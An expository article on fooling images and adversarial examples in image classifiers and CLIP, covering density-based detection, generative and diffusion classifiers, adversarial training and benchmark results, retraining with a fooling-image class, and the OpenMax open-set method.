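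RBF networks, by contrast, become less confident far from their training images. Each unit outputs $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where *d* is the distance from a stored training image and *γ* sets how quickly the response fades. Far from all the training images, every score approaches zero, so the softmax approaches an even split. Hein and colleagues calculated the distance needed for ten classes, with *γ* = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes. Every confidence lies between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.64 from every training image. However, Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that RBF networks performed poorly on ordinary digits and were hard to train in deeper versions.

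The ReLU theorem concerns rays that continue forever, but pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem cannot guarantee that any displayable picture gets high confidence. To see whether the effect matters in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved the values back into the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

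These are valid images, but they no longer look like the original noise. Multiplying by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the pixel values above the maximum, and clipping them to that maximum leaves a mostly white image with scattered darker or coloured specks. The evidence of overconfidence on valid images therefore comes from these experiments, while the theorem explains why confidence should tend to rise with distance.

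### Checking whether an image is probable

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resist adversarial images, though another form of generative training might still help. They tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that classifies without a separate discriminative network on top. It mislabelled 97.5% of their adversarial digits but only 0.88% of ordinary ones. This result is only weak evidence about fooling images, because the experiment used altered digits and counted wrong labels, without checking whether the model gave those digits an unusually low *p*(*x*).

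Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested *p*(*x*) directly in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute an exact density for any image, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then compared its densities for new CIFAR-10 images with those for house numbers from SVHN, a dataset not used in training. The house numbers had higher densities on average, at 2.389 bits per dimension compared with 3.464 for the CIFAR-10 images (a lower number means a higher density).

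The model thus gave higher densities to the unfamiliar images. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has about 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to MNIST digits. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

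Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of pixel values. A bell curve is highest at its centre, so values packed around the centre have a higher average density than the more scattered values used to fit the curve. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. For a simplified Glow, they derived an approximation in which this difference in spread gives SVHN the higher density whatever weights the model has learned. Consistent with this explanation, making images greyer raised their density. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

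A filter that rejects images with low *p*(*x*) could therefore miss some fooling images. The SPOOF pictures of Gupta and colleagues, for example, are black except for a few per cent of the canvas, so they might get a high density for the same reason that uniform images do. Static should be easier to reject because its pixels are unpredictable.

One possible fix is to reject images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. In a standard bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, so an image at the centre is suspicious because its density is too high. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies this idea to groups of images. With a Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities, the test could not reliably reject CIFAR images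 without also rejecting new faces, because their densities overlapped too much. The overlap was smaller for PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, so the test's success depends on the model as well as the data.

### Classifiers built from generative models

Another approach is to use the generative model itself as the classifier. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) presents a classifier that labels an image by how well it can be explained as each digit. A convolutional network gave high confidence to unrecognisable images far from the data, but the generative classifier did not. Nguyen and colleagues hoped for this behaviour, though MNIST is a much simpler dataset than ImageNet.

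More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add noise to a picture and have the model predict that noise once for each possible label. The prediction should be most accurate with the right label. If *E*ₖ(*x*) is the average squared error with label *k*, the confidence in class *y* is

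$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k(x)}}$$

They tested this on 512 CIFAR-10 images with adversarial changes of up to 8 to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Three earlier generative classifiers got 0%, 0% and 8.2% of the altered images right, while the diffusion classifier got 35.94%. Its accuracy rose to 75.67% when a clean-up step first moved each image slightly towards higher *p*(*x*). This beat the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, which scored 70.9%. An attack designed to keep *p*(*x*) high, and so avoid the clean-up, was no more effective.

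Much of the gain seems to come from the clean-up step, since an ordinary discriminative network scored 71.68% with that step and no diffusion classifier. Chen and colleagues also show that an ideal diffusion model would score 100%, but their "ideal" model has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images, so it has in effect been trained on the test set.

These figures are for adversarial examples. A fooling image could still receive high confidence, because the formula has the same form as the softmax and depends only on differences between the errors. To catch an image that fits every class badly, the classifier would also have to check the size of the errors, much as Nguyen and colleagues proposed checking *p*(*x*).

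Generative training may still discourage the reliance on a few features that fooling images exploit. A discriminative network can label a baseball from its red stitching alone, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two approaches on five datasets in which misleading clues, such as a bird's background, no longer predict the label for some test examples. The generative classifiers did best on all five. On the hardest group of bird images, their accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method. But the researchers point out that resistance to adversarial examples does not carry over to this kind of change, so success on one problem is weak evidence about the other.

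Computation is another obstacle. The basic diffusion classifier has to run its model for every class at every noise level, which would be very slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues modified the model to handle all the classes at once, but it still needs a run for every noise level. A faster option is to train a small classifier on features from a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that this gives some resistance to adversarial examples, though less than the best adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models only to improve the training of an ordinary classifier, so labeling an image takes no extra computation.

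### High scores without a softmax

The softmax may also be part of the cause, since its outputs must sum to 100% even when no class fits. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave each class a separate output, so that all ten could be low at once, the error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%. More than two thirds of the noise images still got a confident label, however, so the softmax can't be the whole explanation.

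Freiberger and colleagues made single images that each match ten artwork titles. These are a stronger test because CLIP has no fixed list of classes and scores each caption independently. Its scores also don't depend on the magnitudes of the vectors being compared, so they can't grow without limit as a classifier's scores do along a ray.

For an image *x*, a set of captions *C* and a similarity score *s*, the search minimises

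$$L(x) = -\min_{c \in C} s(x, c)$$

At each step, this improves the match with whichever caption currently fits worst. Using an average instead might produce an image that matched a few captions very well and the rest badly. Freiberger and colleagues minimised the loss in three ways. The first followed the gradient from a random image for 1,000 steps. The second, which needs no gradient, evolved images through a decoder for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or roughly 560,000 images. The third started from an existing picture and changed each colour value by at most 15 out of 255. The result had some visible artefacts but still resembled the original picture. It scored between 0.45 and 0.49 with the ten titles, compared with about 0.3 for the real artworks. Limits of 10 or less gave poor results, so these changes are larger than those in a typical adversarial example.

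They repeated the searches with the names of 25 random ImageNet classes. For each validation photograph, they checked whether the fooling image matched the name of the photograph's class better than the photograph itself did. The first two columns of results show how often this happened:

| Search | 25 target classes | 975 other classes | Target classes, corrected CLIP | New image made for corrected CLIP |
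|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from a random image | 99.92% | 87.3% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution | 97.92% | 74.02% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Gradient, from an existing picture | 99.76% | 88.63% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

One image therefore scored higher than nearly every real photograph from 25 classes. It also scored higher than most photographs from classes the search had not targeted, probably because many ImageNet classes are related. Even an image made for all 1,000 classes at once scored at least as high as most real photographs.

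If the directions of ten captions are all at right angles to one another, as if the captions had nothing in common, a direction exactly midway between them has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each one. That is as high as the similarity between a real picture and a caption that fits it well. If the captions have something in common, the similarity can be higher.

Real matches score so low because CLIP places images and captions in separate parts of its space, a separation called the modality gap. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that this gap lets unnatural images match captions better than photographs can. They tested this by moving the image and caption directions towards each other, by an amount chosen to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. As the last two columns of the table show, the existing fooling images almost stopped working after this correction. New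 ones made for the corrected model worked better, but not as well as the originals had on the uncorrected model. The gap therefore seems to be an important cause, but not the only one.

The problem also occurs without CLIP's training method. SigLIP, a newer model, learns from each pairing of image and caption separately and uses no softmax, even during training. Meaningless images made for SigLIP still clearly outscored real photographs. A softmax can make a poor match look certain, but a model can give meaningless images high scores without one.

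*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) raised the scores further. Its search maximises an image's average similarity to all the captions while penalising uneven scores and pixel values outside a chosen range. Starting from a picture of sunflowers, it reached an average similarity of nearly 0.66 with the ten artwork titles. The scores of these images depend heavily on colour. Converting the images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the original images, and a detector based on this difference was 91% accurate. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to keep the score high in both colour and greyscale, but they did not test the detector against images optimised to do so.

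## Training networks on the images that fooled them

One way to repair a network is to add the images that fooled it to its training set, with the right labels, and train again. An altered photograph of a cat gets the label "cat", and fooling images get an extra class of their own. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with adversarial examples, and Nguyen and colleagues with fooling images. But anyone can repeat the search that found these images on the retrained network, and the repair has worked only if the search is less successful than before.

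### First attempts on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training digits and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples. The test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size gets 1.6% with weight decay alone, and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training.

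Szegedy and colleagues saw this gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the digits themselves, and trained the layers above on the results. They kept a separate pool of examples for every layer, and those made for the higher layers seemed the most useful. The 1.2% is an error rate on ordinary digits, so it doesn't measure whether the network had become harder to fool.

The L-BFGS search was too slow for extensive experiments of this kind. The fast gradient sign method needs only one extra backward pass, which allowed Goodfellow and colleagues to make new adversarial examples at every training step. They minimised

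$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

with *α* = 0.5, so that half the loss came from the original digit and half from its altered copy. Because the program computes each copy from the current weights, the examples keep up with the network as it learns. This is adversarial training.

Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% at *ε* = 0.25. It also cut the test error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, which Goodfellow and colleagues then lowered further by enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network had a test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it.

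Random noise of the same size could not replace adversarial perturbations in training. After training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, the network still mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial digits. On average, random noise has no component along the direction that raises the loss, so it rarely produces hard examples for the network to learn from.

The adversarially trained network still made its mistakes with high confidence, 81.4% on average. Its 17.9% error rate may also understate its weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues measured that rate with the same one-step method that had supplied the training images, but images made to fool the original network produced an error rate of 19.6%. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should do at least as well as one aimed at a different network, so the one-step method probably missed some errors.

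### The effect on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the effect of adversarial training can be calculated exactly. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and call *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The worst change of size *ε* lowers the margin by *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖*w*‖₁. Training on the worst case therefore means minimising the average of

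$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

With 784 weights of average size 0.01 and *ε* = 0.25, the worst perturbation reduces the margin by 1.96. An adversary can therefore push a correctly classified digit with a margin of 1.5 across the boundary.

This changes which pixels are worth using. Suppose that a pixel has an average brightness of 0.7 in 3s and 0.5 in 7s. A weight of size |*w*| on that pixel adds 0.1|*w*| to the average margin, so the pixel is useful in ordinary training. But an attack subtracts 0.25|*w*|, more than the weight adds. By this rough calculation, which ignores how pixels vary together, a pixel helps only if its average differs between the classes by more than 2*ε*, or 0.5. Hundreds of pixels that differ only slightly drop out, leaving those in the strokes that clearly separate a 3 from a 7.

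Goodfellow and colleagues observed something similar in their deep network. After adversarial training, its first-layer weights were more localised and easier to interpret.

Ordinary weight decay can also penalise ‖*w*‖₁, but it works less well. In the formula above, the penalty is inside the loss and stops having an effect once the margin is large enough, whereas weight decay keeps shrinking the weights even then. In the maxout network, a decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but did not improve its test error.

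### Minimising the worst case

Madry and colleagues developed the now standard version of adversarial training in 2017. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the problem as a minimum over a maximum, which for a limit on L-infinity size is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner part searches for the change *δ* to each training image that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the loss on those altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues' method fits the same scheme, using one gradient step for the inner search and also training on the original images.

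Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner search, taking several small gradient-sign steps and pulling back any colour value that had moved more than *ε* from the original. For example, suppose a colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 4 and steps of 3. If the gradient is positive twice and then negative, the value goes to 103, then to 106 (pulled back to 104), then to 101. A single step of 4 would have left it at 104. Several steps can therefore follow a curved loss surface, which one step cannot.

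Each inner step needs another pass forward and back through the network. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. To save time, they use small images and weak attacks for most of the training, then finish with a short stage that uses full-sized images and three-step attacks. On ImageNet, replacing three steps with one in this last stage reduced accuracy under a 20-step attack from 52.5% to 50.6% and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 73.0% to 75.0%.

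The inner search may miss the worst change, so this training doesn't guarantee that the network will resist every allowed change. Some researchers train networks for which they can prove that no allowed change to a given image alters its label. For one such network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, this has been proved for 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images, but the network labels only 44.73% of the unaltered images correctly.

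### Current robust accuracy and its cost

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack within a fixed limit. RobustBench tests networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which can change each colour value by at most 8/255. A network trained in the ordinary way scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Madry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% under attack, and the top entry on RobustBench's leaderboard, from 2024, scores 73.71%.

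In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. For ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, Wang and colleagues raised the best result from 59.6% to 71.0% in 2024.

| Network | Dataset and limit | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
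| Madry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top entry on RobustBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Best earlier network | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

An attacker allowed to change each pixel value by up to 8 steps can still make Wu and colleagues' network misclassify about 22% of the CIFAR-10 images it otherwise gets right. With half that limit, an attacker can do the same to about 15% of the ImageNet images that Wang and colleagues' network gets right.

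Much of the progress has come from more data. CIFAR-10 is small, so Wu and colleagues added 50 million images from a diffusion model. In a shorter experiment with a smaller network, robust accuracy against a 40-step attack was 56.85% after training on real CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on about a billion captioned images from the web. They found that enlarging the network helped little without more data. When they trained only on ImageNet, moving to a larger network tripled the computation but added 0.2 points of accuracy under a 20-step attack. With about 13 million images, the same move added 2.2 points. Their final network also resisted some kinds of perturbation it had not trained on, scoring 70.4% against those with an L2 size of up to 2.

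Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is only an upper limit, because a better attack may find errors that AutoAttack missed. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A stronger attack cut that to 73.10%, which moved it below the current top entry. Another defence dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%.

The table also understates how much accuracy robust networks usually lose on unaltered images. RobustBench's top network scores only about one point less on these images than the ordinary one, but it is larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or the most similar design. On average, the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images was 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet, at the limits used above.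 The loss was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has more classes and fewer images of each, and 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5.

About half of Bunzel's comparisons rely on a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Using only exact matches changes the CIFAR-10 loss to 7.9 points and doesn't change the ImageNet figure. Both figures are averages over networks published since 2018, and the more recent ones tend to lose less.

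### An extra class for fooling images

Fooling images have no correct label among the existing classes, so Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling images" class. They evolved CPPN images against a first network, put them in the new class, and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new images against the second network. On MNIST, they repeated this until they had fifteen networks, each after the first trained on images that had fooled its predecessors.

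The first retrained MNIST network had 6,000 fooling images in its training set, about as many as there are examples of each digit. Each later network's training set had 1,000 more. By the fifteenth network, roughly a quarter of the training set consisted of fooling images, but the search still found new ones that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but recovered each time. Errors on real digits stayed at about 1% throughout.

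On ImageNet, a single round of retraining had a different result. Nguyen and colleagues added a new class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class, and retrained AlexNet from scratch. The network's median confidence in images evolved to fool it fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the new class was no bigger than the others.

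Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. A digit is itself a simple pattern of light and dark strokes, while a photograph has textures and irregularities that a CPPN seldom produces.

To see what the retrained AlexNet had learned, the researchers showed it 70 CPPN pictures that people had evolved on Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, though it had never seen pictures like these. It had evidently learned to recognise the general style of CPPN images, which helps explain why it was harder to fool with new ones.

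This makes the fall to 11.7% less reassuring. The Picbreeder pictures showed recognisable objects, so the network was rejecting some pictures because of how they were made. The search that produced the 11.7% also used the same CPPN encoding as the training images, so a method that draws in another style might produce fooling images that the network does not assign to the new class.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without reducing its accuracy on real digits. Changing the noise by one gradient step fooled it again. Unlike adversarial training, this training did not noticeably improve accuracy on ordinary test images.

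Training on fooling images is difficult partly because the space to cover is so large. Adversarial training has to control the network's output only in a small box around each training image, where the correct label is known. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8 steps in each direction allows each colour value at most 17 of its 256 levels, so the boxes around all 60,000 images together contain less than one in 10^3600 of the possible pictures. Fooling images can come from almost anywhere outside these boxes, and the network has to learn to assign them to a new class from a few thousand examples.

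### Retraining against a different search

SPOOF, the single-pixel search of Gupta and colleagues, produces nearly empty black images that look nothing like a CPPN's. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck when every single change lowers confidence, but that rarely seems to happen here. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, SPOOF needed only 13,700 queries per class to reach a median confidence of 95%. On an MNIST-trained LeNet, it reached 99.68% with about an eighth of the queries that the older evolutionary searches used, though it had to change 21% of the pixels in the much smaller image.

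The black background is not essential. Starting from white delayed the rise in confidence somewhat, and starting from random pixels delayed it most.

Gupta and colleagues then repeated the retraining experiment with all three searches: CPPN evolution, direct evolution of the pixels, and SPOOF. For each, they added a class of 12,000 fooling images, using 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. They retrained only the network's last layer. Accuracy on real photographs recovered within ten passes through the data. The table gives the median confidence that each search reached before and after retraining.

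| Network | Search | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

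Retraining clearly worked in one case, direct evolution on ResNet-50. The network's confidence in the evolved images fell from 79.51% to 2.60%, and the share of classes for which evolution succeeded fell from 96.44% to 35.40%. In the other cases the changes were small, and in several of them confidence rose.

The SPOOF rows compare searches of different lengths. On the retrained networks, SPOOF's confidence scores were still rising after 50,000 queries, so Gupta and colleagues allowed it 150,000. Retraining slowed SPOOF down, but the longer search made up for the delay, so the higher final figures don't mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool.

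Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection. Their experiment supports this for retraining the last layer, but not necessarily for retraining a whole network. On AlexNet, their CPPN figure fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had seen a fall from 88.1% to 11.7% with about the same number of fooling images. The main difference is that Nguyen and colleagues retrained every layer.

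That difference could well explain the gap. The last layer only computes weighted sums of features from earlier layers. If those features respond to a few scattered specks much as they respond to a real object, new weights in the last layer can do little to separate the two. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly expected adversarial training to help only where the trainable part of the network was flexible enough to learn to resist, and a last layer alone is not flexible enough. A fair test would repeatedly retrain all the layers on SPOOF images, as Nguyen and colleagues did on MNIST.

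### Recognisable images from robust networks

Adversarial training was meant to counter small perturbations, but it also changes what a network responds to far from any photograph. In 2019, Engstrom, Santurkar and colleagues found that following the gradient upward on an adversarially trained network tends to produce recognisable objects, while on an ordinary network it mostly produces patterns that mean nothing to people. Nguyen and colleagues had to add blurring and other restrictions to their search before anything recognisable appeared, whereas adversarial training changes the network itself.

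The linear classifier suggests why. If adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint features that a small change can imitate, following the gradient can no longer raise the score by adding thousands of them. It must instead add the larger features that remain, which are more often visible to people.

If this is right, the two failures share part of their cause. A network that relies on faint, easily forged patterns will change its label when someone adds them to a photograph, and will give high confidence to an image that contains little else. Training the network to resist perturbations then also makes it less confident about fooling images, even when the training set contains none. We would not expect this if fooling images arose only because networks had never been trained on images unlike photographs.

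Adversarially trained networks still have fooling images, so the shared cause can't be the whole explanation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte optimised small images to make two networks disagree. People tended to side with the robust network when only one was robust, but when both were, people often could not recognise anything in the images. Adversarial training constrains how a network responds to images close to its training images, and an unrestricted search can still reach images farther away.

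Reznik and colleagues wanted images that people could classify, so they searched among the outputs of an image generator instead of adjusting pixels freely. Using four of the most robust ImageNet networks, they made 1,008 images that two of the networks confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

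Each network's labels matched people's choices on about half of the images made with it, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because whichever label a person picks matches exactly one of the two networks. The small spread around that average does show that no network was consistently closer to people than the others.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. The images were selected to be hard for robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, a network can resist small perturbations and still place the boundary between two kinds of object differently from people.

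## Rejecting inputs that match no known class

Bendale and Boult used the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to test whether a trained AlexNet could reject them without retraining. Retraining with an extra class for fooling images helps only with images that resemble the examples in that class. Bendale and Boult call such examples "known unknowns" and point out that nobody can collect examples of every kind of input a network might receive.

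In open set recognition, a classifier must label images from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown classes. OpenMax, a method for this task, replaces the softmax at the end of the network and adds an output for "unknown".

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues gave open set recognition its first formal definition in 2013. They started from the risk of labelling things that lie far from any training example. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, write this open space risk for a class *k* as

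$$R = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is positive wherever the classifier accepts *x* as class *k*. *O* is the open space, far from the training examples, and *S* is the open space plus the region around them. The ratio is the share of everything accepted as class *k* that lies far from the training examples.

Suppose each input is a single number and all the training examples of "cat" lie between 0 and 10. A classifier that accepts everything from 0 to 1,000 as a cat has an open space risk of 990/1,000, or 99%. One that accepts only 0 to 12 has a risk of 2/12, or 17%. Rejecting every input would reduce the risk to zero, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the error on the training data.

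A threshold on softmax confidence filters out some unfamiliar images, but Bendale and Boult argue that it rejects uncertain inputs rather than unknown ones. Confidence is low when the network gives two or more classes similar probabilities, but it can be very high far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues later proved for ReLU networks. The threshold is weakest against fooling images because they are made by searching for images that the network classifies with high confidence.

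### The pattern of scores

OpenMax uses the whole activation vector instead of only the winning class's share. Given a photograph of a hammerhead shark, AlexNet gives a high score to "hammerhead", fairly high scores to other sharks, whales and large fish, and low scores to birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult suggest that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of scores.

A fooling image usually has the wrong pattern of scores across classes. The search that produced it rewarded only confidence in one class, and one way to raise that confidence is to lower the other classes' scores. An image evolved for "hammerhead" may therefore get a high hammerhead score without the scores for whales and other sharks that a real hammerhead photo would get.

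To measure how unusual a pattern is, OpenMax needs some preparation after the network has finished training:

1. For each class, take the training photographs that the network labels correctly and average their activation vectors. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of those photographs' activation vectors to the mean.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

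In the notes to their code, Bendale and Boult report that AlexNet correctly labelled 1,224 of the 1,300 training photographs in one ImageNet class. The fit uses the 1.6% of those 1,224 that are farthest from the class average, because they show how far an image can be from the average and still belong to the class. The distance is a weighted mixture of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Euclidean distance alone worked nearly as well, but cosine distance alone could not limit the open space, because two vectors can point the same way and still be far apart.

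The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many measurements. Under fairly general conditions, such extremes follow one of three families of distribution, and the Weibull is one of them. Its distribution function is

$$F(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}}$$

where *d* is the distance and the fit supplies *τ*, *λ* and *κ*, which set the curve's starting point, scale and shape. OpenMax treats *F*(*d*) as the probability that an image is an outlier for the class. With *τ* = 0, *λ* = 2 and *κ* = 4, for example, the outlier probability is 6% at a distance of 1, 63% at 2 and 99.4% at 3.

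### Moving points to "unknown"

For a new image, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest scores and multiplies each score by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is small if the image is an outlier for that class. The total amount removed from the ten scores becomes the score for "unknown". OpenMax then applies the softmax formula to all 1,001 scores. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the winning class's probability is below a threshold. The threshold is still needed for cases such as an unlisted species of shark, which may produce a normal shark pattern with low scores throughout.

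Bendale and Boult print the weight for the class ranked *i* among the top *α* as

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, e^{-\left(\frac{\|x-\tau_i\|}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

This conflicts with their text, which says the weight uses the Weibull distribution function. The exponential is one minus that function, so it is largest for images close to the class mean. Taken literally, the formula would lower the scores of typical images and leave those of outliers unchanged. The conference proceedings version has the same formula. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, write the weight with the distribution function and then, in the next line, replace that function with the same exponential.

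Working code uses the distribution function. *OpenNet* (Hassen and Chan, 2020), which calls Bendale and Boult's own library for the Weibull fit, computes

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha + 1 - i}{\alpha}\, F(d_i)$$

The fraction in front differs too. In the code, the top class gets the full correction and lower-ranked classes get progressively less. In the printed formula, the top class gets only nine tenths of the correction when *α* = 10, and none when *α* = 1.

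Suppose a network with three classes gives an image scores of 10, 4 and 2. OpenMax revises only the top class, at full weight, and finds an outlier probability of 0.9. The weight is 0.1, so the top class keeps 1 point and the other 9 go to "unknown":

| Class | Original score | Softmax confidence | Revised score | OpenMax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 99.7% | 1 | 0.03% |
| Second | 4 | 0.25% | 4 | 0.67% |
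| Third | 2 | 0.03% | 2 | 0.09% |
| Unknown | none | none | 9 | 99.2% |

With an outlier probability of 0.1, the top class would keep 9 points and 99.2% of the probability. At 0.5, the top class and the unknown class would tie, so the result changes quickly around that value. With the exponential from the printed formula, the outlier in the table would have kept 9 points and been accepted as a member of the first class.

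Unlike softmax confidence, the result also depends on the absolute size of the scores. Subtracting 10 from all three original scores would leave the softmax unchanged, but it would make the top score zero, so OpenMax would have no points to move.

### Results on 80,000 images

The test used AlexNet and three groups of images. The first was the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The second was 15,000 photographs from about 360 classes in the 2010 ImageNet contest but not the 2012 one, so AlexNet had no label for them. The third was 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, 15 for each class, some evolved and some made by following the gradient.

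Bendale and Boult chose the settings on other data and set the threshold without using fooling images. Fitting more than 20 distances made OpenMax better at rejecting unfamiliar images, but it also rejected more of the validation photographs. Revising more than ten classes made almost no difference, probably because the lower-ranked scores are too small to matter.

They measured performance with the F-measure, which is

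$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of validation photographs that the system labels correctly, and *FP* is the number it labels incorrectly. *FN* is the number of unknown-class and fooling images that it accepts as a known class. OpenMax scored 0.595, compared with 0.407 for an earlier open set method, a linear classifier applied to the same activation vectors.

Bendale and Boult also report that OpenMax improves accuracy, rather than the F-measure, by 4.3% over softmax with the best threshold and by 12.3% over plain AlexNet. Of the 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than the thresholded softmax and 9,847 more than plain AlexNet. Plain AlexNet cannot reject anything, so it gets all 30,000 unfamiliar images wrong. OpenMax's net gain over plain AlexNet is about a third of those 30,000, after subtracting any photographs that OpenMax wrongly rejects.

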